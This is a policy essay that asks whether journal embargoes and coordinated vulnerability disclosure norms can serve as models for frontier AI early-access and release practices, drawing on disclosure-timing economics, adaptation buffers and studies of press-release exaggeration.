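# Could embargo and coordinated disclosure norms govern frontier model releases?

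## How embargoes, advance briefings and coordinated disclosure work

An embargo is an agreement under which someone receives information early and promises not to publish it before a set time. Scientific and medical journals make such agreements with reporters every week, and government agencies and companies use them for announcements. Software security has a related practice called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which a person who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker privately and publishes the flaw once a fix exists or a deadline passes.

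Developers of frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level of their time, now do something similar by letting some outsiders use a model before the public can. In June 2026 the US government set out a scheme for such access in Executive Order 14409. Early access is meant to give governments, independent testers and the people who defend computer networks time to prepare. Journals and security researchers have used their own versions for decades, and these differ in who learns what, how far ahead, and what they may do with it.

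### A paper under embargo

After *Nature* accepts a paper, weeks or even months may pass before it appears (Parthasarathy 2006, *Science in the News*). According to Springer Nature's *Information for press and public information officers*, the publisher's press office alerts the authors' universities and funders soon after acceptance, and again about a week before publication, when it has an exact time. Until the date is firm, the authors may not discuss the accepted paper with the media.

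About a week before publication, registered journalists receive a press release that summarises the coming papers. They can also read each paper in full on a closed website, along with any accompanying commentary, extra images and contact details for an author. Notice periods vary by publisher. EurekAlert! (2018), a news service that the publisher of *Science* runs for journals and universities, lets its clients post material up to two weeks ahead, while *Science* itself allows four days. Most reporters in a 2017 survey of the service's users thought five days was best.

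Many journalists receive embargoed material, but journals decide who qualifies. *Science* was e-mailing about 5,400 journalists each week when Cartwright wrote *Mind the hack* in the late 2000s. Newcomers have to show credentials, which for a freelancer means published work, as the science journalist Cutts (2026) explains in *What is research journal embargo?* Journals can also withdraw access. In 2024 the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) stopped giving early access to outlets that mainly serve health professionals. The Association of Health Care Journalists objected, and the journal restored their access within about a month (AHCJ, 2024).

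The reporter now has several days to read the paper, interview the authors and ask an outside expert about it. The expert needs to see the paper too, and Cutts tells beginners to make sure the expert understands that it is confidential. So the paper reaches people who have no agreement with the journal and have only promised the reporter to keep it confidential.

The embargo lifts when the paper first appears. PLOS's *Embargo Policy*, for example, sets the time at 2 p.m. Eastern on the day of publication. Stories about the paper then come out at the same time, so reporters who take time to check theirs aren't scooped.

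Journalists keep embargoes mostly because the usual penalty for breaking one is loss of access. Cartwright calls the arrangement a "gentleman's agreement" with no legal obligation behind it. Vincent Kiernan, a journalism instructor who wrote a book on the subject, disagrees in an essay for the American Physical Society (APS). He thinks reporters have an ethical and a legal duty to keep such promises, though no duty to go on making them. In December 1998 the *Daily Express*, a British newspaper, deliberately broke the embargo on a *Science* paper about cloned cattle that it had obtained through EurekAlert!, and the service suspended the newspaper, five of its staff reporters and two freelancers for six months, according to *Journal Embargoes* (Lewis, 1999).

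The organisations that enforce embargoes have a lot of discretion. In March 2019 Reuters published the results of two heart valve trials a day before the American College of Cardiology was due to present them. According to an editor's account on a cardiology news site, TCTMD's *My Takeaways From ACC 2019* (2019), NEJM imposed no penalty because the break was unintentional and Reuters had reported it first. The college barred Reuters from its next annual meeting and from the embargoed material for it. The college's *ACC21 Media Communication Policies* later listed penalties that included a year without embargo access and removal of the research from the programme. The terms can be harsher for researchers. Martin Leon, who helped lead one of the valve trials, had signed a legal document with personal penalties for even an accidental breach.

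Journals have a reason to be lenient with large outlets because they want the coverage. According to Lewis, Robert Lee Hotz of the *Los Angeles Times* told a 1999 meeting of science writers that he suspected this.

### Origins, and the Ingelfinger rule

Embargoes began because reporters asked for them. On Cartwright's account, science editors at newspapers and news agencies began demanding advance copies of papers in the 1920s so that they could work through difficult material before writing. Publishers gave in, and by the 1950s most elite journals were sending out copies under embargo. Kiernan, in an APS essay, dates the start to the 1930s and 1940s, but he agrees that the request came from journalists, who wanted to prove to scientists that they could be accurate. Scientists and officials then noticed that the arrangement let them control the timing of news.

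The Ingelfinger rule, often confused with the embargo, is a journal's policy of refusing papers whose findings have already become public. Franz Ingelfinger, then editor of NEJM, stated it in 1969. Barata and Medeiros (2026), in *The scientific journal, beyond experts*, trace the rule to a dispute in which critics attacked Ingelfinger for refusing to print a scheduled report because *Medical World News* had published it first.

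AHCJ's glossary entry *Ingelfinger rule* reproduces the rule's original wording. The rule excluded a paper if it or its "essential substance" had been published or submitted elsewhere, including in newspapers. Meeting abstracts and press reports of public talks did not count. Ingelfinger treated an interview as prior publication if the researcher supplied illustrations or if the printed version covered practically all the main points of the later manuscript.

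Reporters who break an embargo, which lasts about a week, risk losing access. Authors who break the rule against prior publication risk rejection, and the rule applies from submission onward, perhaps for months. The rule has had wider effects than the embargo. Leifert (2002), the press manager of the American Geophysical Union, complained in *Who Broke the Embargo?* that scientists pulled out of press conferences about work they were presenting openly at the same meeting. Some had not yet submitted a paper and only thought they might. *Nature* now tells authors that conference talks and preprints (papers posted online before review) do not count as prior publication, and that they may answer reporters' questions about them.

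The two restrictions can also interfere with each other. In June 2000, news leaked about a week early that *Science* would publish images suggesting water on Mars. Some reporters had the story from their own sources and so were not bound by the embargo, but the scientists still could not talk to them. David Whitehouse of the BBC wrote that brackish water appeared to be seeping out from beneath the surface, but the images showed only the remains of springs, possibly two million years old. Cartwright blames the error more on the rule for authors than on the broken embargo.

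### Close-hold embargoes

A close-hold embargo also forbids recipients to consult outside experts before it lifts. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used one for new medical device rules in January 2011. After health journalists protested, it adopted a policy that let reporters show embargoed material to third parties who agreed to keep it confidential. Documents that Scientific American obtained for *How the FDA Manipulates the Media* show that the agency resumed the practice anyway. In April 2014 it briefed selected outlets on its e-cigarette rules a day ahead and told them not to contact anyone else for comment. NASW's *Is this hated embargo practice ending?* (2017) reports that by January 2017 the agency's departing media chief was saying it had banned close-hold embargoes in writing.

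A 2014 case from astrophysics shows the harm from the extra condition most clearly. The Harvard-Smithsonian Center for Astrophysics announced signs of gravitational waves from the early universe. Reporters with advance copies could consult only scientists who had already seen the papers, and the center's list of those scientists included theorists but no experimentalists. The signal turned out to come from cosmic dust, and Scientific American noted that only an experimentalist was likely to spot the mistake. Early access to an AI model is likewise much less useful to a tester whose confidentiality agreement rules out consulting the right specialist.

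### Coordinated vulnerability disclosure

An attacker who learns of an unfixed software flaw can exploit it, so the finder reports it privately to the software's maker. The maker checks the report, then writes and distributes a patch (a correction to the code). The finder or the maker then publishes the details. Security people used to call this "responsible disclosure". OpenSSF's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* prefers "coordinated" because the finder and maker each have their own interests and have to reach an agreement.

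If a maker does not answer, a finder can turn to a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, the center tries to verify the report, decides whether to take the case, contacts the maker and begins planning for publication. A deadline puts pressure on the maker to act. Under CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the center publishes 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch exists, though it may change the date if, for example, attackers are already using the flaw.

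Project Zero, Google's team that looks for software flaws, allows longer. Under its policy (Google Project Zero, 2019, since updated), the maker has 90 days to fix a flaw. If users can get a fix within that time, the team publishes the details 30 days after the fix; if not, it publishes them on day 90. In July 2025 the team began a trial in which it also announces, within about a week of reporting a flaw, that it has done so and when the deadline falls. Willis (2025) explained that patches stall when the maker of a component has fixed it but the firms that build it into their products have not yet passed the fix on. On this view, a flaw is fixed for a user only when the user has installed the update.

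A journal picks its publication date to suit its own production schedule, and little happens if a reporter is not ready. In vulnerability disclosure, the deadline is meant to make the recipient act.

### Early access to official statistics

Governments give a short list of ministers or officials early access to economic figures, such as the monthly unemployment rate, so that they can prepare a response. Reporters have sometimes had early access too, in a "lock-up". For many years the US Department of Labor let them read its employment report and draft their stories in a room without outside connections, and they could transmit only at the release hour. Ministers can see UK government figures at most 24 hours before release, and the Office for National Statistics stopped giving them early access to its own figures in 2017.

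These windows are short because the figures move markets. Recipients may prepare statements but may not trade on the figures or share them.

### How an AI model reaches the public

Training a model produces a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. The developer normally keeps this file on servers it controls, and the stages that follow differ mainly in who is allowed to use the model.

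The developer's staff first use the model internally for programming and research, and the public may not know that it exists. For outside testing, the developer gives evaluators, such as the UK's AI Security Institute or the non-profit METR, access to test the model for dangerous abilities such as hacking. They usually send the model prompts and study its responses without receiving its weights, and the developer's terms govern what they may publish and when.

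In a restricted release, the developer gives the model only to selected organisations, either before general release or instead of it. Anthropic did this in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, through a programme for defenders called Project Glasswing. In a general release, any customer can use the model, usually through an app or a paid interface, and the developer can still watch for misuse, block accounts or withdraw the model. The developer gives up that control when it releases an open-weight model, because anyone can download, run and modify the parameters.

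Some models skip stages, and some go straight from internal use to open weights. When outsiders get early access to a model, or to information about it, the preparation window is the time between that first access and the model's general release. It corresponds to a journal's embargo week or Project Zero's 90 days.

| Arrangement | Who is told | What they receive | For how long | What they may do with it | Who enforces |
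| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Journal embargo | Registered reporters | Full paper, press release, author contacts | Usually a few days to a week | Interview authors, consult experts in confidence, prepare a story | The journal or news service, by ending access |
| Close-hold embargo | A few invited reporters | A briefing or document | About a day at the FDA | Prepare a story without outside comment | The agency, by dropping offenders from later briefings |
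| Coordinated vulnerability disclosure | The software's maker, sometimes a coordinator | Technical description of a flaw | 45 days at CERT/CC; up to 90 at Google Project Zero, then 30 more if a fix arrives in time | Write and distribute a patch | The finder or coordinator, by publishing at the deadline |
| Early access to official statistics | Listed officials; reporters in a lock-up | The figures and the text of the release | Minutes to a day | Prepare statements or stories; no trading, no passing on | The statistical agency, with the law behind it |
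| Outside testing of a model | Government and private evaluators | Use of the model, sometimes documents | Often days or weeks | Test it, report to the developer, publish on agreed terms | The developer, by contract and by closing access |
| Restricted release of a model | Selected organisations | Use of the model | Until general release, or with no fixed end | Use it for agreed purposes, such as finding flaws in their own systems | The developer, by contract and by closing access |

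A journal embargo delays news of a finding, while a held-back launch delays use of a model. During the delay, the developer forgoes revenue from customers who can't use the model, and the selected organisations have an ability that others lack. The model's existence may be public throughout, as when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview while withholding it from general customers.

At the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, the technique of splicing genes from one organism into another, about 16 reporters accepted an embargo until the three-day meeting ended. Lewis reports that it held, even after a stray story appeared halfway through. The scientists, meanwhile, were considering a moratorium on the experiments until someone could show that they were reasonably safe. The embargo lasted three days and required only that the people present keep their word, whereas a moratorium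 needs the cooperation of every laboratory able to do the work, including those not represented at the meeting.

Software flaws are the closer parallel to model releases, since knowing about a flaw is most of what an attacker needs to exploit it. But while a patch can fix one flaw, no single patch can protect against a model that can find new ones. Defenders have to search and repair their own systems one after another, and access to the model helps them do that far more than reading about it under embargo.

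## When advance notice helps: models of disclosure timing

Telling some people early reduces harm if they can use the time to protect themselves or others, and if people who would do harm don't get the same information in the meantime. During the delay, everyone else stays exposed to a danger they haven't been told about or goes without something useful. Economists have modeled this trade-off most precisely for software flaws.

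### The best deadline for a software flaw

In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) model a software maker that chooses when to release a patch and a planner that chooses how long to keep the flaw secret. The planner considers everyone's costs, as CERT/CC is supposed to.

The longer the maker takes to write a patch, the less the patch costs, but customers' losses grow every day as some attackers find the flaw on their own. The maker bears only part of those losses, for instance through lost sales. Suppose C(t) is the cost of a patch released on day t, L(t) is customers' losses up to that day, and λ is the fraction of the losses that falls on the maker. The maker minimises C(t) + λL(t), but the planner would minimise C(t) + L(t). Because λ is less than 1, a maker left alone patches too late.

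Once a flaw is published, every attacker can use it and losses grow faster. Each day without a patch then costs the software's maker more, so a publication deadline speeds up patching.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, a patch finished on day t costs 1,600/t. Customers lose 1 unit a day while the flaw is secret and 4 a day once it is public, and the maker bears a quarter of those losses. Left alone, the maker patches on day 80, but the planner would prefer day 40. If the planner promises to publish on day 40, the maker's own losses after that date will be 1 unit a day, which is enough to make it finish on the deadline. A 20-day deadline would be worse, because the maker would still take 40 days and customers would be exposed to every attacker for the last 20. If publication only doubled customers' losses, the maker would miss a 40-day deadline and patch on day 57, so the planner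 would do best to wait until then to publish.

Arora, Telang and Xu reach the same general result, that the planner should shorten the secret period to hurry the maker. Sometimes the patch and the publication then coincide. They also find that a longer secret period does not always produce a better patch. In another version of the model, some users can protect themselves without a patch, for example by switching off the faulty feature. The planner can then publish sooner, but this sometimes raises total losses and hurts users who have no such option.

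*Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* adds users who decide whether an update is worth installing. In its model, disclosure can be the best policy only when a hacker can easily search for unknown flaws. If searching is hard, an update mostly shows hackers where to look, which harms users who are slow to install it. AI models that find flaws make searching easier, which on this logic strengthens the case for prompt disclosure.

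The result about deadlines doesn't carry over directly to AI launches. Software makers respond to the threat of publication because they have to do the repairs and would otherwise put them off. An AI developer with a finished model is usually in a hurry to release it, and doesn't run the hospitals and power grids that need repairing. So a fixed waiting period holds the developer back, while the launch date puts pressure on the defenders. The λ problem also applies to defenders. A water company doesn't bear all of its town's losses when the supply fails, so it may prepare too little even with plenty of notice.

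### When knowledge helps defenders more than attackers

In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the larger versions of GPT-2, a text-generating model, because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It released them in stages and, borrowing a term from software security, called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Two master's students at Brown University replicated the model to show that withholding it was futile. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, pointed out that software researchers often delay publication by only about a month, while OpenAI was taking several.

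Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) thought in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that AI researchers were borrowing these lessons too readily. Their framework lists conditions under which published research helps defenders more than attackers.

Attackers gain most if they are skilled enough to use the research but not to have done it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability a "Goldilocks zone". A well-funded state laboratory might have made the discovery anyway, and an amateur may not be able to apply it. Releasing code helps less skilled attackers, and releasing model weights helps people who couldn't afford to train the model.

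Defenders gain from a warning if it is new to them and they can understand it. It also helps if publication draws more people into looking for a solution. But an effective solution has to exist, and it has to spread at a reasonable cost. Software usually meets both conditions, since its maker can often write a patch within weeks and send it out automatically. Physical locks don't meet both. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace such systems building by building. Nuclear weapons are an extreme case, because a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help defenders build better bunkers.

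Shevlane and Dafoe argue that much AI misuse is closer to the problem of flawed physical locks, which are harder to fix than software. When they wrote, criminals had recently used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. That fraud works because people recognise each other by voice, and no one can patch that habit. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

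Giving defenders a head start, instead of publishing to everyone at once, postpones the attackers' gains, but it doesn't affect whether a solution exists or how easily it spreads. A bank with two months' notice of better voice cloning can change how its staff verify callers, but it can't re-educate all its customers. Advance notice helps more with models that find software flaws, the models that now worry governments most, because engineers can fix those flaws. Spreading the fixes is still difficult in places such as factories and hospitals, where equipment often doesn't update itself.

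Researchers often defend publication by saying that someone else will publish soon anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe ask them to set this argument aside and consider what decision they would want "rolled out across the whole field". The same reasoning applies to norms about launches. A developer whose rival will launch next month gains little security by waiting alone, but if every developer waited, the gain could be large. A rule that binds all of them may be worth having even if none would follow it voluntarily.

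The framework covers only security. Shevlane and Dafoe warn that the general benefits of sharing a technology may outweigh a loss of security, so their conclusion alone isn't enough to decide whether to delay a model.

### Adaptation buffers

A preparation window assumes that someone can hold a capability back. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, starts from the fact that nobody can do so for long. She defines an "adaptation buffer" as the time between when the most advanced models show a dangerous ability and when models with that ability are widely available. During the buffer, society knows what attackers will soon be able to do.

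Toner was answering Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who had proposed keeping dangerous models from spreading by tracking chips, locking down model weights and building in safeguards. She distinguishes between controlling the most advanced models of the day and controlling a fixed level of ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. Training the most advanced model costs more each year, so few organisations can do it, but the cost of matching any given level of ability falls quickly. She says a capability that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip in a laptop only a couple of years later. Controls aimed at a fixed level of ability would therefore have to cover more and more people and would become less and less effective.

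Nuclear weapons are a useful contrast. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) says that stopping their spread has required inspections, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. It notes that enforcement was at least partly possible because the weapons depend on enriched uranium. Toner asks readers to imagine the amount of uranium needed shrinking until anyone with a large plot of land had enough in the soil.

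Toner describes two ways to lengthen an adaptation buffer. One is to delay wide availability, for example by keeping new models private for months or years before anyone releases an open equivalent. The other is to recognise the danger sooner, as developers do when they run trials of how much a model helps people make biological weapons. Such a trial can start the buffer before the model launches, and its results needn't be secret. So the buffer can be much longer than the preparation window before any one launch.

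Much of the work she suggests for the buffer doesn't use AI. Governments could train the operators of power and water systems, plan for recovery after a large cyberattack, screen orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile protective equipment. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had already argued for this kind of adaptation, by which they mean reducing the harm from a capability that has spread rather than preventing its spread.

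Toner is not confident that buffers will be long enough. Someone might find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, or the repairs might be too difficult. She also limits her argument to misuse by people and doesn't expect adaptation to work as well against AI systems that escape human control.

### Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities

In June 2024, after interviewing 66 experts, a group of researchers proposed Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities, a system for starting that preparation early. It is loosely based on coordinated vulnerability disclosure. A dual-use capability here is an AI ability that could seriously threaten public safety but may also have protective uses, such as finding flaws in software or designing proteins.

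The process begins with a finder, who discovers the capability. The finder is usually the developer but can be an outside evaluator, an independent researcher or a government tester. The finder reports to a coordinator, preferably an office in the US government. The proposal recommends that Congress require developers to report. The coordinator judges how serious the report is and passes it to the defenders best placed to respond, which might be the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) for a hacking ability or the health department for a biological one. Each risk would have a standing working group that includes companies, so the coordinator could warn all the relevant people at once. The most serious cases would go to the National Security Council.

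In one of the proposal's hypothetical cases, a model suddenly becomes good at breaking into critical infrastructure. Its developer notices partway through training and tells the coordinator, who alerts CISA. CISA confirms the result while the developer tightens security around the model. Agencies and the developer then use the model to find and patch weaknesses in several industries. A year later, a hostile country builds a model with similar abilities and achieves little with it.

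The plan depends on attackers not knowing about the capability or not having a model with it. The proposal takes private reports, a central coordinator and triage rules from software security, and the idea of giving each risk to a specialist agency from critical infrastructure protection. But it has no obvious counterpart to the threat of publication. News that a model can break into power stations would pressure thousands of operators at once, rather than one maker, and attackers would learn what to look for.

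The researchers suggested several possible hosts for the coordinator. In a version published by the Federation of American Scientists, they chose the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls. They expected between 100 and 1,000 reports a year and a budget of about $8 million. Many of the experts they interviewed complained that existing definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague, which would lead some companies to report everything and others nothing.

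The US government has since built parts of this, at least for cyber risks. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, which the White House (2026) launched in July as Gold Eagle. It accepts reports of software flaws but not of what models can do. The order also provides for developers to give the government early access to frontier models whose cyber abilities pass a classified threshold. The government and the developer then choose trusted partners to receive the model before general release. This resembles the proposal's path from finder to defender. The threshold partly answers the complaint about vague definitions, although only people with access to it know where it lies.

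Participation in Gold Eagle is voluntary, while the 2024 researchers wanted Congress to require reports. The law firm Mayer Brown noted in *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) that the announcement also left open how long participants would keep findings private and whether software makers had promised to write patches. For biological risks, an article in War on the Rocks found no established channel between government and industry. AI companies have done better at warning each other. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that its member AI developers now confidentially share information about vulnerabilities. That helps them secure their own models, but it doesn't warn hospitals or electricity companies.

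### A worked model with invented numbers

Putting the arguments together requires some numbers. All those below are invented, and they only show which facts matter.

Suppose defenders with W days to prepare finish a share 1 − exp(−W/60) of their repairs. They work quickly at first, then more slowly as the easy repairs run out. They finish 39% in 30 days and 78% in 90, so tripling the time only roughly doubles the work.

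Now suppose that each organisation with early access has a 0.0001 chance of leaking on any given day. With N recipients and a window of W days, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − exp(−0.0001·N·W). For 30 days, that is 14% with 50 recipients and 45% with 200. If a leak gives attackers the same ability, the head start ends that day. The last two columns of the table show the average share of repairs defenders would finish before a leak or the launch, whichever came first.

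| Window | Repairs finished with no leak | Chance of a leak, 50 recipients | Chance of a leak, 200 recipients | Average finished in time, 50 recipients | Average finished in time, 200 recipients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days | 21% | 7% | 24% | 20% | 18% |
| 30 days | 39% | 14% | 45% | 37% | 30% |
| 90 days | 78% | 36% | 83% | 66% | 44% |

A longer window helps despite the leaks, but much less with 200 recipients. The larger group can still protect more systems, because recipients mostly repair their own. If 50 organisations run 40% of the important systems and 200 run 70%, a 30-day window protects about 15% of all important systems with the smaller group and 21% with the larger one.

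The three window lengths in the table come from negotiations over an executive order. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that a May draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model, some in industry wanted 14, and President Trump signed an order allowing 30. But those 30 days come before trusted partners receive the model, so an electricity company among the partners would not have started its repairs when the period ended. The 39% would therefore apply only to systems that the government could repair itself.

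Lengthening the advance-notice window stops helping defenders once it exceeds the rival lag, the time until another developer offers a similar capability without the restriction. If the lag is 45 days, defenders can finish 53% of their repairs ahead of attackers. A 90-day window would not raise that share, and customers would wait another 45 days.

The result therefore depends on four quantities that have to be measured: how fast defenders work, how often recipients leak, how long rivals take to catch up, and how much people who would have benefited from the model lose by waiting. If defenders worked three times more slowly, they would finish 15% of the repairs in 30 days, not 39%. If each recipient were a tenth as likely to leak, the chance of a leak among 200 of them over 30 days would fall from 45% to 6%. Researchers have measured leaks of official statistics, the speed of software patching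 and the lags between rival models, though not under the conditions of a model launch. The shape of the repair curve is also a guess, because organisations that need weeks to train staff and get approval would repair very little in the first month. Aspen Digital, a policy group that wants public rules for early access, argues for matching the timeline to what defenders can absorb, which a fixed number of days can't do.

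The benefits users lose during a delay can be compared with the harm that preparation prevents by measuring both in days of the model's benefits. If leaks and rivals are ignored and complete preparation would prevent harm equal to 300 days of benefits, the best window is about 97 days. For harm equal to 120 days of benefits, the best window is 42 days, and for 60 or less, the developer should launch at once. Slower defenders don't always justify a longer wait. If their repairs took three times as long, harm equal to 120 days of benefits would no longer justify any delay, because each day of waiting would prevent too little of it.

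## What journal embargoes do to news coverage: surveys and content analyses

Embargoes are meant to improve news coverage by giving reporters time to check a paper, much as a preparation window is meant to improve defences. Because news stories are public, researchers have been able to compare more than a thousand of them with the papers and press releases behind them. They know a fair amount about which papers reporters choose and what they copy, but much less about the effect of the embargo itself.

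### Which papers reach the news

For his book *Embargoed Science* (2006), Kiernan surveyed 25 US daily newspapers and conducted interviews. He concluded that embargoes encourage pack journalism, in which reporters cover a story largely because their competitors will. In a WNYC Studios radio interview, also titled *Embargoed Science*, he said that embargoes steer reporters towards several "eureka moments" a week and away from sceptical reporting on fraud or ethics in science.

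Leifert, whose employer published its journals without embargoes, complained that every Thursday and Friday the world's media announced the same findings from *Nature* and *Science*. Editors set aside space for these papers because rivals would run them, and then assumed they must be the week's most important science. The effect can be large for a single paper. When NEJM published a Toronto study linking mobile phone calls to car crashes, 17 of the largest US newspapers put it on the front page, according to the health reporter Peter Wehrwein.

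Journals choose which papers to promote to the press. *Press releases* (2002) reports interviews with press officers at nine prominent medical journals. Seven routinely issued releases, and at each of those an editor and the press office picked the papers they thought newsworthy. A *PLoS Biology* paper on the ultrasonic songs of male mice was downloaded more than 40,000 times in a week after heavy press coverage. Parthasarathy, writing in the same journal, quoted the lead author's view that the attention was disproportionate, and she acknowledged that the embargo system gives journals free marketing.

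The stronger claim that a few elite journals control what the public reads is less well supported, at least for medicine. *Media Coverage of Medical Journals* (Selvaraj, Borkar and Prasad, 2014) compared 75 clinical papers covered by five of the largest US newspapers with 75 papers from five leading general medical journals. The covered papers came from journals with a median impact factor (roughly, citations per article) of 5.4, against 30.0 for the leading journals. Only 16% came from NEJM and 7% from JAMA. The newspapers also chose weaker research, with randomised trials making up 17% of the papers they covered, against 35% of those from the leading journals.

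So newspapers cover research from well beyond the elite journals. But Selvaraj and colleagues counted each study once, however many newspapers covered it. The mobile phone study would have counted once despite appearing on 17 front pages, so we can't tell from their data how much newspaper space the elite journals get.

News coverage of medical research would probably cluster around publication dates even without embargoes, because reporters and researchers have other reasons to wait. Entwistle (1994), in *Information flows affecting coverage of medical research in the UK quality press*, interviewed press officers and medical correspondents, and analysed newspaper articles based on papers in the *British Medical Journal* (BMJ) and *The Lancet*. The correspondents couldn't evaluate research themselves, so they relied on peer review as a check on quality. Researchers kept quiet until their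 work was in print because of journals' rules against prior publication.

### Publicity and later citations

News coverage may also change what scientists read. The sociologist David Phillips and his colleagues compared NEJM papers that the *New York Times* covered in 1979 with papers of the same category, in the same issues, that it did not cover. The covered papers got 73% more citations in the first year, and significantly more in each of the ten years after publication, according to a press release from his university (UCSD, 1991).

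The *Times* might simply have picked better papers. Phillips tested this with a strike. For about three months in 1978 the newspaper printed a reduced edition for the record but sold no copies to the public. Its staff were still choosing papers, but readers didn't hear about them, and the chosen papers gained no citation advantage. Phillips concluded that publicity itself brought citations. His result is a clever piece of evidence, though it rests on the papers of a single strike. (The university's press release was under embargo too, until 6 p.m. on the evening before publication.)

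Kiernan followed this up in 2003 by studying papers from four elite journals and their coverage in 24 daily newspapers and on the big television networks' evening news. Lemke, Mazarakis and Peters (2023) report in *Path model of the interplay between the promotion and the received attention* that he found no significant link between coverage in the *Times* and citations once he accounted for coverage elsewhere. This is what one would expect if outlets cover the same papers at the same time, since any increase in citations could not then be attributed to a single outlet.

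After allowing for the journal's prestige, Lemke and colleagues found only a weak link between news mentions and citations in a sample of 67,581 articles (0.054 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match). This makes a general effect as large as 73% hard to believe. The citation studies also don't test the effect of the embargo. The papers Phillips compared came from the same issues of the same journal, so they presumably reached reporters on the same terms.

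### What reporters copy from press releases

The best measurements concern the press releases that usually accompany embargoed papers. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) collected 462 health-related releases that 20 leading UK universities issued in 2011, the papers they described, and 668 news stories about them. Coders looked for claims that went further than the paper. If a study found only that stressed people drink more wine, for example, a story saying that wine causes stress would count as exaggerated.

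Two years later the same group repeated the exercise with journals. In *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016) analysed 534 press releases about papers in *The Lancet*, the *BMJ*, *Science*, *Nature* and four of *Nature*'s sister journals, along with 582 news stories.

| Type of exaggeration | Who issued the release | Releases that exaggerated | Stories that exaggerated when the release did | Stories that exaggerated when the release did not |
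| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stronger advice than in the paper | Universities | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Stronger causal claim from a correlation | Universities | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Animal or cell results applied to people | Universities | 36% | 86% | 10% |
| Stronger advice than in the paper | Journals | 23% | 46% | 25% |
| Stronger causal claim from a correlation | Journals | 21% | 80% | 26% |

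In the university sample, 39% of stories about correlations made too strong a causal claim. If press releases caused the whole difference, accurate releases would have lowered this to about 18%. The true effect may be smaller, because a finding that tempts a press officer to exaggerate may also tempt a reporter. Both studies analyzed existing texts, so they can't rule this out. The journals' releases were more accurate than the universities', but 38% of the resulting stories about correlations still overstated causation.

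Exaggerated press releases didn't clearly get more coverage. Among university releases, the exaggerated ones got into the news about seven percentage points more often for all three types of exaggeration, but that gap could easily be due to chance. Among journal releases, those with inflated advice got less coverage than the others (34% against 53%), and those with inflated causal claims got more (66% against 49%), though the second difference fell just short of statistical significance. I wouldn't read much into either journal result.

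Caveats in press releases also carry over to the news. Sumner and colleagues pooled their two samples, 996 press releases in all, and found that only about 15% of the relevant ones included a caveat, such as a note that the study couldn't prove cause. The odds of a caveat in the news were more than nine times higher when the release had one, and releases with caveats did not get significantly less coverage.

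Some of the distortion starts with the scientists. Yavchitz, Boutron and colleagues (2012), in *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage*, checked 70 press releases about randomised trials for "spin". They defined this as reporting that plays up a treatment's benefit, for instance by highlighting a minor result when the main one had failed. They found spin in 47% of the releases. It appeared in 93% of releases when the conclusion of the paper's abstract had spin, and in 17% when it did not. They found news stories about 41 of the trials, and all 19 stories that followed a release with spin repeated it.

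Yavchitz and colleagues then asked assessors to judge each treatment using only the full paper or only the press release. The assessors judged 54% of the treatments beneficial from the papers and 79% from the press releases.

Many of the reporters in the journal sample could have read the full paper days before publishing, because *Nature* and *Science* both give early access. Yet when a press release made an inflated causal claim, four in five stories repeated it. Early access alone evidently doesn't make recipients check what the supplier tells them, though reporters with no notice might have done worse. The risk is similar when an AI developer writes the documents that accompany early access to its model, especially if it also controls what evaluators may publish.

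### Embargo or selection

Only Lemke's group has tried to measure the embargo's effect separately from that of the press release. In an earlier study, described in Pesquisa FAPESP's *Science highlighted by journalism*, the group compared 715 papers that publishers had promoted in embargo e-mails in 2016 and 2017 with other papers from the same journals. Four years after publication, the promoted papers averaged 26.3 citations, compared with 14.6 for the others, and had up to ten times as many mentions in mainstream news.

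The 2023 study by Lemke and colleagues began with 34,413 articles that had appeared in a press release on EurekAlert!, an embargo e-mail or both, and matched nearly all of them to an unpromoted article from the same journal and year. Only 953 had appeared in an embargo e-mail. A single statistical model estimated the contributions of the e-mail, the release and the journal's prestige. An embargo e-mail was associated with about 0.61 standard deviations more news mentions, a press release with 0.57, and each additional standard deviation of journal prestige with 0.14.

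Those figures don't isolate the effect of embargoes, because publishers use their e-mails to promote papers that they expect to make news, and many of these would have made news anyway. Lemke and colleagues found it odd that a message to a limited list of reporters should do more for a paper than a release anyone can read, and they suspect that publishers reserve the e-mails for more remarkable papers.

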